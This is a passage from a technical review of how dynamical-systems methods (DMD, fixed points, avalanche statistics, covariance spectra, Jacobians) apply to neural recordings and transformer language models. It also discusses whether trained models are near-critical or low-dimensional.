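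Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked whether the patterns researchers find in neural populations are an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena. The activity of single neurons changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated, and similar conditions produce similar responses. Any of these could contribute to an apparent rotation. To test this, Elsayed and Cunningham generated artificial recordings that preserve the correlations across times, neurons and conditions but are otherwise as random as possible. A pattern is evidence of structure beyond these correlations only if it is stronger in the real recording than in the artificial ones.

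### Fitting a linear rule

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits a linear rule without requiring it to be a rotation. It takes pairs of successive states, x(t) and x(t+1), and finds the matrix A that minimises the squared error of the prediction x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t), usually after reducing the states to their leading principal directions. It returns the eigenvectors of A, called modes, and their eigenvalues. For example, a pair of complex eigenvalues of size 0.9 at angles of ±30 degrees describes a pattern that shrinks by 10% at each step and completes a rotation every 12 steps.

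A linear rule can describe a nonlinear system if one follows the right quantities. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². This rule is nonlinear, but the three quantities x, y and x² together follow a linear one, because x² becomes 0.81x². Koopman theory generalises this idea. If F is the rule that takes each state to the next, the Koopman operator K acts on functions g of the state:

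(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

The Koopman operator K acts on functions g of a system's state. It is linear in g even when the system's dynamics F are nonlinear, but for most systems, representing K exactly requires infinitely many functions. Standard dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) approximates K using only the coordinates of the state.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied DMD to seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they recorded the hidden states at every layer on 100 questions and fitted a single rank-100 matrix to all the transitions between layers.

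In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 18.4% of the state's length. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear, except at the two ends of the network. The share of variance explained, calculated as one minus the squared error, was about 0.99 between layers 3 and 33, but −0.04 for the first transition and 0.73 for the last.

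However, successive states in a residual stream are similar anyway. Kayal and Dashti compared the fitted matrix with a prediction of no change on five of their subjects. Predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, and the fitted matrix reduced this to 19.0%. By their formula, predicting no change already explains 0.94 of the variance. They also tried a nonlinear version of DMD, but its best error was 64%, much worse than predicting no change, so its comparison with the linear version is weak evidence about whether the layers are linear.

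The fitted matrix describes the average transition over many texts and layers, so it also differs from a Jacobian, which describes the response to a small change at one point. For example, the best straight line through x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a slope of about 1, but at some points the function magnifies a small change in x elevenfold. The eigenvalues of a fitted matrix therefore can't show whether a model is at the edge of chaos.

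Kayal and Dashti used the modes mainly to compare subjects. Each subject's "fingerprint" is the subspace spanned by its 50 strongest modes, and the distance between two fingerprints depends on the angles between the subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. When they split a subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half, the two fingerprints were nearest matches 97% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their nearest neighbours, which may mean that the model processes quantitative subjects in similar ways.

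The fingerprints reliably identify a question's subject, but this may have little to do with dynamics. Questions on the same subject share vocabulary, so their activations probably lie along similar directions at every layer. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with a static description, such as the principal directions of the same hidden states.

Their results suggest that a static description would do about as well. The category score was 72% with either the top 50 modes or all 100. The span of all 100 modes doesn't depend on how the fitted matrix divides the space into modes. It is close to the span of the leading principal directions because neighbouring layers have similar states.

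### Finding fixed points

For recurrent networks, researchers can study the trained rule itself instead of inferring it from recordings. Sussillo and Barak introduced the standard method in 2013. Its input is a trained network that takes a state h to F(h), with its external input held constant. Starting from many states that the network visits, one uses gradient descent to minimise

q(h) = ½ · ‖F(h) − h‖²

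A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, where the network would stay, and a state with a small nonzero q is a slow point, where the network changes slowly. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point show whether nearby states approach it or move away. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They found a line of nearly fixed points. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, so its position tracked the balance of positive and negative words so far.

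This method doesn't transfer to an ordinary transformer when its layers are treated as time steps, because each layer has different weights. If one layer leaves a state unchanged, the next may still change it. The method suits looped models, which run the same layer repeatedly.

Fernando and Guitchounts tested for attraction by replacing the state at a chosen layer with points from a grid, typically ten by ten, in the plane of the top two components, and tracking it over the next 12 half-layers. They used a single prompt. States that they moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, while those moved at layer 0 or 31 often ended up far away. In the shorter version, they instead report a pull towards the original state after changes at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers, and call the result preliminary.

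The two accounts disagree about layer 0 and the later layers, so they don't establish where, or whether, the model corrects errors. The replacement also removed everything outside the two components, leaving states unlike any the model normally computes. Smaller changes in random directions, repeated on many prompts, would be a better test.

### Counting avalanches

In 2003, Beggs and Plenz reported that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex follow a power law, as they would near a critical point. Their method divides a recording into short time bins and defines an avalanche as an unbroken run of bins that each have at least one active neuron. The avalanche's duration D is the number of bins, and its size S is the total activity. The method yields the exponents τ for the distribution of sizes, α for the distribution of durations, and γ for how average size grows with duration.

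Near a critical point, the exponents should satisfy

γ = (α − 1) / (τ − 1)

This "crackling" relation is the stricter test that untrained tanh networks passed. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023) summarises results from brains, where τ and α vary between recordings from 1.5 to about 3, while γ stays between about 1.1 and 1.3.

Another proposed sign of criticality is that patterns of active and silent neurons follow Zipf's law, meaning that the probability of a pattern is inversely proportional to its rank from most to least common.

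Mora and Bialek explain the link to physics in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010). They define the energy of a pattern as −ln P, where P is its probability, and the entropy at a given energy as the logarithm of the number of patterns with about that energy. Under Zipf's law, entropy rises exactly as fast as energy. In a large physical system, this happens at a critical point, where no single energy is strongly preferred.

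### How hidden variables produce the same statistics

Neurons that don't interact at all can also follow Zipf's law. Suppose that each of 100 neurons fires with probability p in every time bin, independently of the others. If p is always 0.2, nearly every pattern has around 20 active neurons. Now suppose that a hidden variable, such as the brightness of a scene, changes p from bin to bin, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The number of active neurons k is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. All patterns with the same k have the same probability, which is

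P = 1 / (101 · C(100, k))

where C(100, k) is the number of patterns with k active neurons. Taking logarithms gives −ln P = ln C(100, k) + ln 101. Energy and entropy therefore differ only by a constant, as at a critical point. Between k = 10 and k = 20, the probability of a pattern falls by a factor of 31 million while its rank rises by a factor of about 36 million, so the result is very close to Zipf's law.

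*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) proved this for a much wider class of systems. The hidden variable doesn't need a special distribution. In the paper's example with 100 neurons, Zipf's law held when the hidden variable's standard deviation was between 1 and 100, but not when it was 0.1, because the neurons' activity then hardly varied. The law still held after adding random interactions between the neurons.

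They also analysed recordings from a blowfly neuron that responds to motion. Its spike patterns over 40 milliseconds closely followed Zipf's law. So did those of a simulated neuron that simply responded to the same motion and paused for about 2 milliseconds after each spike.

Zipf's law may be better evidence for a hidden variable than for some kinds of criticality. According to *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023), fluctuations at the critical point of a mean-field model are too small to produce an observable Zipf's law.

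Hidden variables can produce avalanches in a similar way. A bin is silent only if every neuron is silent, so a modest change in a shared input can shift the probability of silence, s, by orders of magnitude. While s is constant, avalanches begin at a rate of s(1 − s) per bin and last exactly D bins with probability (1 − s)^(D−1)·s. Their typical length is 1/s, so their lengths do not follow a power law.

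Now suppose that s drifts too slowly to change much during an avalanche. Suppose also that it spends as much time between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, and so on for smaller values. Averaging over s gives

frequency of duration D ∝ 1 / ((D + 1)(D + 2))

For long avalanches, this is a power law with α = 2, so an avalanche that lasts ten times as long is about 100 times as rare.

Avalanches of duration D come mainly from periods when s is near 1/D. If each neuron is rarely active, the average number of active neurons per bin is then about ln D, so avalanche size is about D·ln D. For durations around 100, this looks like a power law with a γ of about 1.2, within the range neuroscientists measure in brains.

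The crackling relation doesn't rule out this explanation. If an avalanche's duration almost determines its size, with S = D^γ, then the avalanches larger than S are those that last longer than S^(1/γ). The share that last this long is proportional to S^(−(α−1)/γ), and the share larger than S is proportional to S^(−(τ−1)). These are the same avalanches, so the exponents must be equal, which gives the crackling relation.

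In simulations, Morrell and colleagues drove 1,024 unconnected neurons with five slowly changing hidden variables. The avalanche exponents were 1.89 for size and 2.11 for duration, and the measured γ of 1.24 matched the value predicted from these exponents. With a single hidden variable, the measured and predicted γ did not match when the variable changed on a timescale of 5,000 steps, but they did when the timescale was longer than about 10,000 steps. Five variables can change faster and still produce a match because their combined strength changes more slowly than any one of them. In a smaller network with one very slow variable, the two values matched for almost any settings that produced avalanches of varied sizes.

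The same mechanism can explain another sign of criticality. Researchers had recorded more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, repeatedly merged the most correlated neurons into clusters, and found that several statistics scaled as power laws of cluster size. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, reproduced these results in a model of unconnected neurons that respond to ten hidden variables. For example, the variance of a cluster's activity grew with its size to the power of 1.37, compared with 1.40 ± 0.06 in the mouse. The model needed at least five hidden variables, and at least half the neurons had to respond to them.

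A few shared variables also produce low-rank activity, so a population with low-dimensional input can pass several standard tests for criticality without being near a critical point. This is a particular concern when a language model's activations are treated as a time series over tokens, because the topic, language and style of a text change slowly and probably affect many units at once. Power-law avalanches in the activations could therefore reflect the text instead of the network.

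### What is harder and easier than in a brain

Some of these methods are poorly suited to transformers. Power laws are convincing only over a wide range, and Morrell and colleagues included simulations in their comparisons only if the scaling covered at least a hundredfold range. In a 32-layer model, an avalanche through the layers can last at most 32 steps, so avalanche durations can't cover that range.

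Unlike a neuron, which is silent most of the time, a coordinate of the residual stream is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as activity. An avalanche count would also depend on the stream's axes, which are arbitrary. The hidden units inside an MLP are a better choice because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately.

Other problems are easier to solve in a language model than in a brain. Researchers can record every unit at once, which avoids the false components that come from combining neurons recorded in different sessions. They can calculate exact derivatives instead of estimating the dynamics from noisy trajectories. They can also run the same text twice, with one small change the second time, and compare the trained model with an untrained copy.

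### Controls for a sound study

| Finding | Simpler explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Curved paths or a few dominant components | Random steps or smooth signals | Random walks with the same step sizes, and an untrained baseline |
| Rotations | The choice of axes, or a fit that allows only rotation | Artificial data with the same correlations, and an unrestricted fit |
| A linear rule predicts the next layer | Successive states are similar | A prediction of no change, with errors measured on new texts |
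| Modes identify a topic | Activations differ by topic at every layer | Principal directions of the same activations |
| States return after a push | The prompt or the size of the push is unusual | Small pushes in random directions on many prompts |
| Power-law avalanches or Zipf's law | Slowly varying hidden variables | Texts chosen to vary less, several thresholds, and a direct measurement of the response to a push |

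Shuffling is often too weak a control. One reader of *The purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data many times and testing whether the original components are unusually large. This test can show that the data are not independent samples, but a random walk would also have unusually large components. The control data need to keep the continuity that a residual stream has by construction.

Schwab and colleagues suggest testing a power law by changing how much the hidden variable varies. In a language model, one could measure avalanches on texts about a mixture of topics, then on texts about a single topic in a similar style. If the power law disappears with the single-topic texts, shared input from the text probably caused it. If it remains, some other hidden variable could still be responsible, so one would also need to vary the network and measure how its response changes.

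## Can a network be near-critical and low-dimensional at the same time?

A network can be both. In the simplest model of a randomly connected network, approaching the critical point makes the activity low-dimensional. But activity can also be low-dimensional far from any critical point, so finding one property doesn't establish the other. In language models, small changes to an activation become concentrated in a few directions by the last layer, but this doesn't show how close the models are to the edge of chaos.

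### Stronger coupling, fewer dimensions

Hu and Sompolinsky (2022), in *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks*, analysed a linear network of N neurons. Each neuron's activity decays over a time τ, while noise and signals from other neurons push it up or down:

τ · dx/dt = −x + J·x + noise

The entries of J are the connection strengths, independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, so the coupling g sets how strongly the neurons affect one another. Above g = 1, some patterns of activity grow without limit, so g = 1 is the critical point.

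Noise reaches a neuron directly, then again after one pass through the connections, after two passes, and so on. Each pass multiplies its average variance by g². Over long periods, the average variance per neuron is therefore 1 + g² + g⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − g²), in units of the noise variance. Hu and Sompolinsky also derived the average squared eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is 1/(1 − g²)⁴. The participation ratio is N times the squared average divided by the average square:

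D = N · (1 − g²)²

| Coupling g | Average variance | D as a share of N | D for 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 5,625 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.036 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.0004 | 4 |

The dimension falls because the network amplifies some patterns much more than others. The eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius g, and the network amplifies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by a factor of about 1/(1 − μ). At g = 0.99, this factor is 100 for μ = 0.99 and 0.5 for μ = −0.99. Close to the critical point, the few patterns with eigenvalues near 1 account for most of the variance.

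The formula is exact only for an infinitely large network. For 1,000 neurons at g = 0.99, it gives a participation ratio of 0.4, which is impossible because the ratio can't be below 1. The formula also gives dimensionality as a fraction of the number of neurons, so the number of dimensions can still be large. A network of a million neurons at g = 0.9 would have about 36,000 dimensions.

Only slow fluctuations become low-dimensional near the critical point. At angular frequency ω, the network behaves as if its coupling were g/√(1 + τ²ω²). For g = 0.99 and ω = 1/τ, the effective coupling is 0.70 and the dimension is 26% of N. A researcher who measured only fast fluctuations would conclude that the network was far from critical.

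Near the critical point, the variances along the principal directions fall roughly as a power law with exponent 3/2, and the pattern is already recognisable at g = 0.7. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* uses a similar model, with random connections and linear dynamics, to reproduce the power-law spectra of brain recordings.

### Low dimension without criticality

A low-dimensional network isn't necessarily near-critical. A network of 1,000 neurons with a coupling of only 0.3 has a participation ratio of 828. If a strong shared signal adds a variance of 10,000 along one direction, the participation ratio falls to about 1.2, even though the coupling hasn't changed and the network is no closer to its critical point.

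The full covariance spectrum can separate the two causes. Hu and Sompolinsky showed that adding a matrix of rank k to the random connections of a large network leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged and produces at most 2k outliers. A shared external signal also appears as an outlier. One can therefore estimate the coupling from the bulk alone. The participation ratio doesn't allow this because it combines all the eigenvalues into one number.

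With too little data, this estimate makes a network look closer to critical than it is. For example, with only as many samples as neurons, the expected share at g = 0.5 falls from 0.56 to 0.36. At g = 0.9 the error is negligible, since the share falls only from 0.036 to 0.035.

*Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) proposes fitting g in this way to recordings of a few hundred neurons. The theoretical curve assumes random connections, so the value fitted to a trained network would show how it compares with a random network, not how far it is from a critical point.

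### Inside the chaotic phase

Above g = 1, activity in a linear network grows without limit, so there is no bounded activity to analyse. If each neuron passes its activity through a tanh function, the activity stays bounded and becomes chaotic. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, computed all N Lyapunov exponents of such networks, one for each independent direction in which the activity can be disturbed.

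The complete set of exponents gives the dimension of the attractor, the set of states to which the network eventually confines itself. One adds up the exponents from the largest down for as long as the sum stays at or above zero, then interpolates:

D = k + (λ_1 + … + λ_k) / |λ_(k+1)|

If the exponents begin 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, their running sums are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The first three sums are positive, so k is 3 and the dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. A small 3-dimensional volume of states would grow and a 4-dimensional one would shrink, so the attractor's dimension is between 3 and 4.

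Engelken and colleagues found that the attractor dimension grows in proportion to N across a hundredfold range of network sizes. As a share of N, it is zero at the onset of chaos and then rises, but it stays below about a tenth even with strong coupling. Input that varies over time can lower it drastically. Near the critical point, networks on both sides of the transition therefore have few dimensions relative to N, although the measures differ, since the attractor dimension, unlike the participation ratio, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

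Working with two AI models, Clark (2026) derived the full set of Lyapunov exponents mathematically in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, solving a problem open since 1988. Clark also highlights an earlier result that limits what can be learned from activations alone. A chaotic tanh network has the same covariance matrix as a noise-driven linear network with the same random connections, even though the linear network is stable, with a negative largest exponent.

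Two networks can have the same principal directions and the same participation ratio while one amplifies disturbances and the other damps them. *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that the effective coupling of the chaotic network stays near-critical throughout the chaotic phase. Fitting g to its activity would give a value just below 1 even deep in that phase, so a near-critical fit can't be used to determine whether a network is at the edge of chaos or in the chaotic phase.

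### Order on top of chaos

Trained networks don't have purely random connections. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied tanh networks whose connections are the sum of a random matrix and a structured one of low rank. In the simplest case, the structured part has rank one:

J_ij = g·χ_ij + m_i·n_j / N

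Here χ is random, and m and n are fixed vectors. The structured part measures how well the network's activity matches n and feeds the result back along m. For large networks, the average input to neuron i is κ·m_i, where κ is the strength of the match.

Without the random part, κ must satisfy

κ = (1/N) · Σ n_j · tanh(κ·m_j)

κ = 0 is always a solution. For small κ, the right-hand side is about κ times the overlap Σ m_j·n_j / N, so a state with a small nonzero κ can sustain itself only once the overlap passes 1. If every m_j is 1 and every n_j is 2.2, there are two more solutions, at about ±2.14, and the network settles into one of them.

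Adding random connections produces four kinds of behaviour. Activity dies out when both randomness and structure are weak. Strong structure gives a steady pattern organised along m, and strong randomness gives ordinary chaos with no preferred direction. When randomness and structure are comparable, the network is chaotic but κ is also nonzero, so the average activity lies along m while the fluctuations spread over all other directions. With an external input, the average response stays in the plane spanned by m and the input.

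Chaos and low-dimensional order can therefore coexist in one network, but the analysis determines which one a researcher sees. The ordered part of the spontaneous activity is a constant average, so subtracting each run's mean removes it and leaves only the high-dimensional fluctuations. Pooling runs that settled into opposite states would instead make m the leading principal direction.

### A few critical directions in mouse cortex

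In *Low-dimensional criticality embedded in high-dimensional awake brain dynamics*, Fontenele, Sooter and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar division in brain recordings. They made 19 recordings of about 44 minutes each in the motor cortex of four awake mice, which were free to run or rest on a wheel. Each recording captured up to 247 units, most of them single neurons. When spikes were counted in 50-millisecond bins, 45% of the principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, so the activity as a whole was high-dimensional.

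They summed the activity of the neurons and defined an avalanche as a period when the sum stayed above a threshold. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws whose exponents satisfied the crackling relation. Then they rebuilt the recording from some of its principal components and repeated the analysis. In an example with 208 units, the first five components gave almost the same power laws, while the other 203 gave none.

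One study estimated the number of critical dimensions by removing components one at a time, starting with the largest, until the power law for avalanche size covered less than a 32-fold range. This rarely took more than three components, and never more than 13. The components just after these had weak correlations between neurons, short memory and nearly Gaussian activity, which are signs of a desynchronised state.

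The critical directions were stable, as those found in the first half of a recording reproduced the summed activity of the second half with a correlation above 0.9 in nearly every case. The average correlation stayed above 0.8 when half of the neurons were discarded, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually active cells. But the power laws appeared only with bins longer than about 10 milliseconds, which fits the linear theory's prediction that only slow fluctuations look critical.

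Fontenele and colleagues also simulated 10,000 units in which each spike briefly raises the firing rates of connected units. They analysed 200 of the units with the same method. When the largest eigenvalue of the connections was 0.99, close to the critical value of 1, the avalanches resembled those in the mice. At 0.9, no bin length produced similar power laws, so longer bins alone don't create the appearance of criticality.

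The simulation had no slowly changing outside signal, though, and hidden variables can produce similar statistics. The mice's running speed is an obvious candidate for such a variable, because it was correlated with activity in the critical directions but not in the desynchronised ones. Avalanche statistics didn't depend on how much of a session a mouse spent running, which is evidence against running as the whole explanation but doesn't rule out other slow influences such as arousal.

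The low number of critical dimensions is also partly a result of the method. Summing over neurons reduces the recording to one signal, and a few leading components reproduced that signal almost perfectly. Removing those components therefore eliminates most of the signal, regardless of the remaining activity. The method would miss critical fluctuations that cancel in the sum. *Is critical brain dynamics more prevalent than previously thought?* gives examples from a model of critical dynamics that analyses of average activity miss.

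Fluctuations that barely show in a network's summed activity may be common. *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* (2019) reports that the summed activity of 155 neurons in the motor cortex of macaques fluctuates weakly, but that correlations between pairs of neurons vary widely. The paper describes this wide spread as a second kind of criticality, in which the network is close to instability even though its summed activity fluctuates little. This is closer to the linear random network, where positive and negative correlations largely cancel in the sum.

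The edge of chaos is of this second kind. Fontenele and colleagues state that their results don't fit edge-of-chaos criticality, because they saw large fluctuations of the whole population, which that theory doesn't predict. Their study is evidence that critical and non-critical activity can coexist in one circuit, but the critical activity they found is a different kind from the one researchers usually propose for deep networks.

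A single label such as "near-critical" may be too coarse for a whole network. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point, with those linked to arousal closest to it.

### The Jacobians of three language models

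Fernando and Guitchounts provide the most detailed measurements of how a disturbance spreads over directions in language models. They computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts. Llama and OLMo each have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while Gemma has 42 layers and a width of 2,560. For OLMo, they repeated the measurements at three points in training, including the start.

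Every layer had expanding modes (eigenvalues with magnitude above 1), which made up 17–30% of all modes in Llama's middle layers. About 98% of all eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each describing a rotation combined with growth or shrinkage. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the models route information through rotations at every depth. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average. Almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex, so the high share in the models doesn't show that training created the rotations.

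In Llama, the overlap between the directions that a layer stretches most and the directions it sends them to rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. On this scale, 1 means a symmetric matrix and 0.016 means unrelated directions. Much of the rise occurs because late layers change the residual stream less, which brings their Jacobians closer to the identity matrix. For the layers' own updates, without the residual connection, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 throughout.

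Gemma's layers together have an effective rank of 5.9, close to Llama's 6.7. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, so most of the narrowing accumulates over depth. OLMo's effective rank fell from about 326 to 42 during training, a factor of about eight, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe the fall as two orders of magnitude. The ratio is that large only if one compares the whole trained model with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was about 4,006.

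Multiplying many matrices causes some narrowing. According to random-matrix theory, the product of 32 independent Gaussian matrices of this width has an effective rank of about 190. This narrowing happens even when successive layers stretch different directions, so it is consistent with the poor alignment between layers measured by Fernando and Guitchounts, and also by Farid. Untrained OLMo has an effective rank above 190, presumably because its residual connections carry most directions through almost unchanged. All three trained models have effective ranks far below 190, so training does more than add random distortions.

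### What happens without non-normality

To find the cause of the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which is zero if the matrix is normal. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, and its remainder is the 10 in the corner. This matrix sends almost every input in nearly the same direction, and its effective rank is 1.0. Changing the 10 to zero raises the effective rank to 2 without changing the eigenvalues.

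They multiplied this remainder by a factor in every layer and recalculated the effective rank of the whole product.

| Model | Remainder removed | Unchanged | Remainder doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In all three models, removing the non-normal part raised the rank about sixfold. In the untrained version of OLMo, the rank hardly changed. Replacing the non-normal part in Llama with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the low rank depends on how training arranged that part, not just on its size. In OLMo, keeping the non-normal part but rotating the whole matrix at random also undid the narrowing, while in Llama the same change raised the rank only to 16.5.

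This is good evidence that non-normality contributes to the narrowing. It is probably not the only cause in Llama and Gemma, because ranks of 45 and 39 are still about 1% of the width. The test involved editing and multiplying matrices, not running an altered model, so it doesn't show how the edits would affect the model's text or whether the model's computations depend on non-normality.

The exact figures depend on the method. The cap of 512 directions may have lowered the untrained figure of 326, and it also applies to OLMo's 314. The unchanged product for trained OLMo has an effective rank of 42 in the main analysis but 55.5 in this one. The two calculations appear to multiply the layers in opposite orders, so they would discard directions at different stages, which would explain the difference.

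They also averaged the 1,000 Jacobians of each layer before multiplying, and an average can have a different rank from the matrices that went into it. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix and the 2×2 matrix that only reverses the sign of the second coordinate both have rank two, but their average erases the second coordinate and has rank one. Averaging can also raise the rank. A 2×2 matrix that keeps only the first coordinate and one that keeps only the second each have rank one, but their average has rank two. Calculating the product separately for each text would avoid the problem.

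### Do seven directions limit what a model can represent?

The measurements don't support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the narrowing limits how many independent features a single forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

An effective rank describes how unequally directions are stretched, and a low value doesn't have to mean that any are lost. Suppose a layer stack multiplies seven directions by 100 and leaves the other 4,089 at their original size. Its effective rank is about 12, yet every direction is preserved, and later computations or a sufficiently precise probe could still read all of them. Whether the weaker directions affect the output depends on how large they are compared with the noise and with the features the model uses.

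A Jacobian also describes only small changes around one input. For example, the closed curve with coordinates (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t) lies in 100 dimensions. A small change in t moves the point along a single direction, so the Jacobian has rank one. But that direction changes with t, and the whole curve varies equally along all 100 dimensions. Similarly, a language model could respond to small changes to each input in about seven directions, but use thousands of directions across all inputs. That would fit the high effective rank of Llama's activations in ordinary text.

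The Jacobians also leave out the context. In real text, a token's final activation depends on the embeddings of all the tokens before it, and attention brings in new information at every layer. For a 100-token prompt, the input has 409,600 coordinates instead of 4,096. Jaca and colleagues see the narrowing as consistent with their own results, which do include context. However, they measured the dimension of generated trajectories rather than the rank of this larger Jacobian.

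Fernando and Guitchounts cite work by James Golden that gives some outside support for strong narrowing. Golden froze the nonlinear parts of Llama 3.2 3B at the values they take for a given input and found that the model's response was concentrated in roughly one to three directions. Golden's method also gives a matrix for one input at a time, so it is similarly limited as a guide to everything the model can represent.

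### From the cloud to the response

One part of the study connects the spread of activations with the response to small changes. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the coordinates of the residual stream by how strongly their values were correlated across texts, then looked for coordinates that were correlated with several groups. In trained OLMo, the Jacobian amplified these bridging coordinates more than the other coordinates in 24 of 32 layers. This was true of 14 layers partway through training and none at the start.

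The median difference was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect was mostly reversed in Gemma. It also concerns individual coordinates, which the architecture doesn't make special. Still, it suggests that training makes the two kinds of structure depend on each other, so a theory that treats the activations and the Jacobians as unrelated would probably be incomplete.

### How to separate the two claims

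None of these results shows that a language model is near a critical point. The effective rank doesn't depend on overall growth, since doubling every layer's Jacobian would leave it unchanged. Finding expanding modes at every layer isn't enough to show near-criticality either, because successive layers stretch different directions.

The two claims are nevertheless compatible. If seven directions in a 32-layer model of width 4,096 keep their size and all the others shrink by 18% per layer, the largest exponent is zero and the effective rank of the product is 7.2, close to the figure for Llama. If all the directions kept their size, the exponent would still be zero, but the effective rank would be 4,096. Untrained residual networks are closer to this second case, so they can be near-critical and high-dimensional.

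The activations of trained models don't resemble those of the near-critical random network. The residual stream in the middle of Llama has an effective rank of about 90% of its width. If that were the participation ratio, the formula (1 − g²)² would give a coupling g of only about 0.23. The comparison is crude, since effective rank is always at least as high as the participation ratio and a transformer doesn't apply one random matrix repeatedly. But it suggests that if Llama is near-critical, its criticality doesn't produce the low-dimensional activity that the simplest theory predicts.

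Calculating the leading finite-time Lyapunov exponents for individual texts, with their full context, would distinguish between the claims. Software can compute how a small change propagates through the whole stack without writing out any layer's Jacobian, and repeating this forwards and backwards finds the largest singular values without discarding directions. Subtracting the growth of the residual stream itself would show how close the largest exponent is to zero, and the gaps between the exponents would show how many directions dominate.

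One could then vary the strength of the residual updates slightly and measure the exponents and the spectrum of the activations again. In the random network, raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the dimension from 3.6% of N to 1%. If the dimension of a language model's activations fell similarly as its largest exponent approached zero, the two properties would probably have a common cause. If the exponent changed but the dimension did not, the low-dimensional structure would more likely come from the text or from directions the model has learned.

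## Which description explains more of what a model computes?

A description explains a model's computation if it helps researchers identify what an activation represents, predict how the output will respond to a change, and make a particular change deliberately. Low-rank structure is most useful for deciding where in the activations to look. Measurements of how disturbances grow are better for finding which changes matter. Some of the most detailed results come from a method that combines both by using Jacobians to find a few meaningful directions.

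Low-rank structure explains most when the task is tiny. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), researchers trained three one-layer language models on sequences drawn from four symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before. The models' weights ended up very different, but the researchers extracted a three-dimensional core, which they describe as causal, from each model's 64-dimensional hidden state. The core can be this small because only the current symbol matters, so the hidden state needs just four values. Four points span at most three dimensions, whereas ordinary text sets no such low limit.

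### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

In larger models, researchers often look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In one common design, the SAE scores every feature, keeps the 50 with the highest scores, and adds them together, each multiplied by its score. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original activation. The dictionary can have many more features than the activation has dimensions, as superposition requires.

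A feature is dead if it almost never gets into the top 50. It receives no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead and waste computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* counts a feature as dead if it is inactive for 10 million tokens, and links the problem to low rank. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the performance lost when that output is removed. The same recovery took 97% of the residual stream's dimensions. The study attributes part of the difference to the matrix that writes the attention heads' results into the stream, because this matrix shrinks some directions further.

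The study calculates effective rank from singular values instead of variances, which gives higher figures than the usual definition. Attention outputs don't always have a lower effective rank than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream.

SAEs trained on attention outputs had far more dead features than SAEs trained on the residual stream. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. At layer 15 of Llama, 55% of the features were dead for attention outputs, compared with 8% for the residual stream. At layer 23, the figures were 57% and 0.1%.

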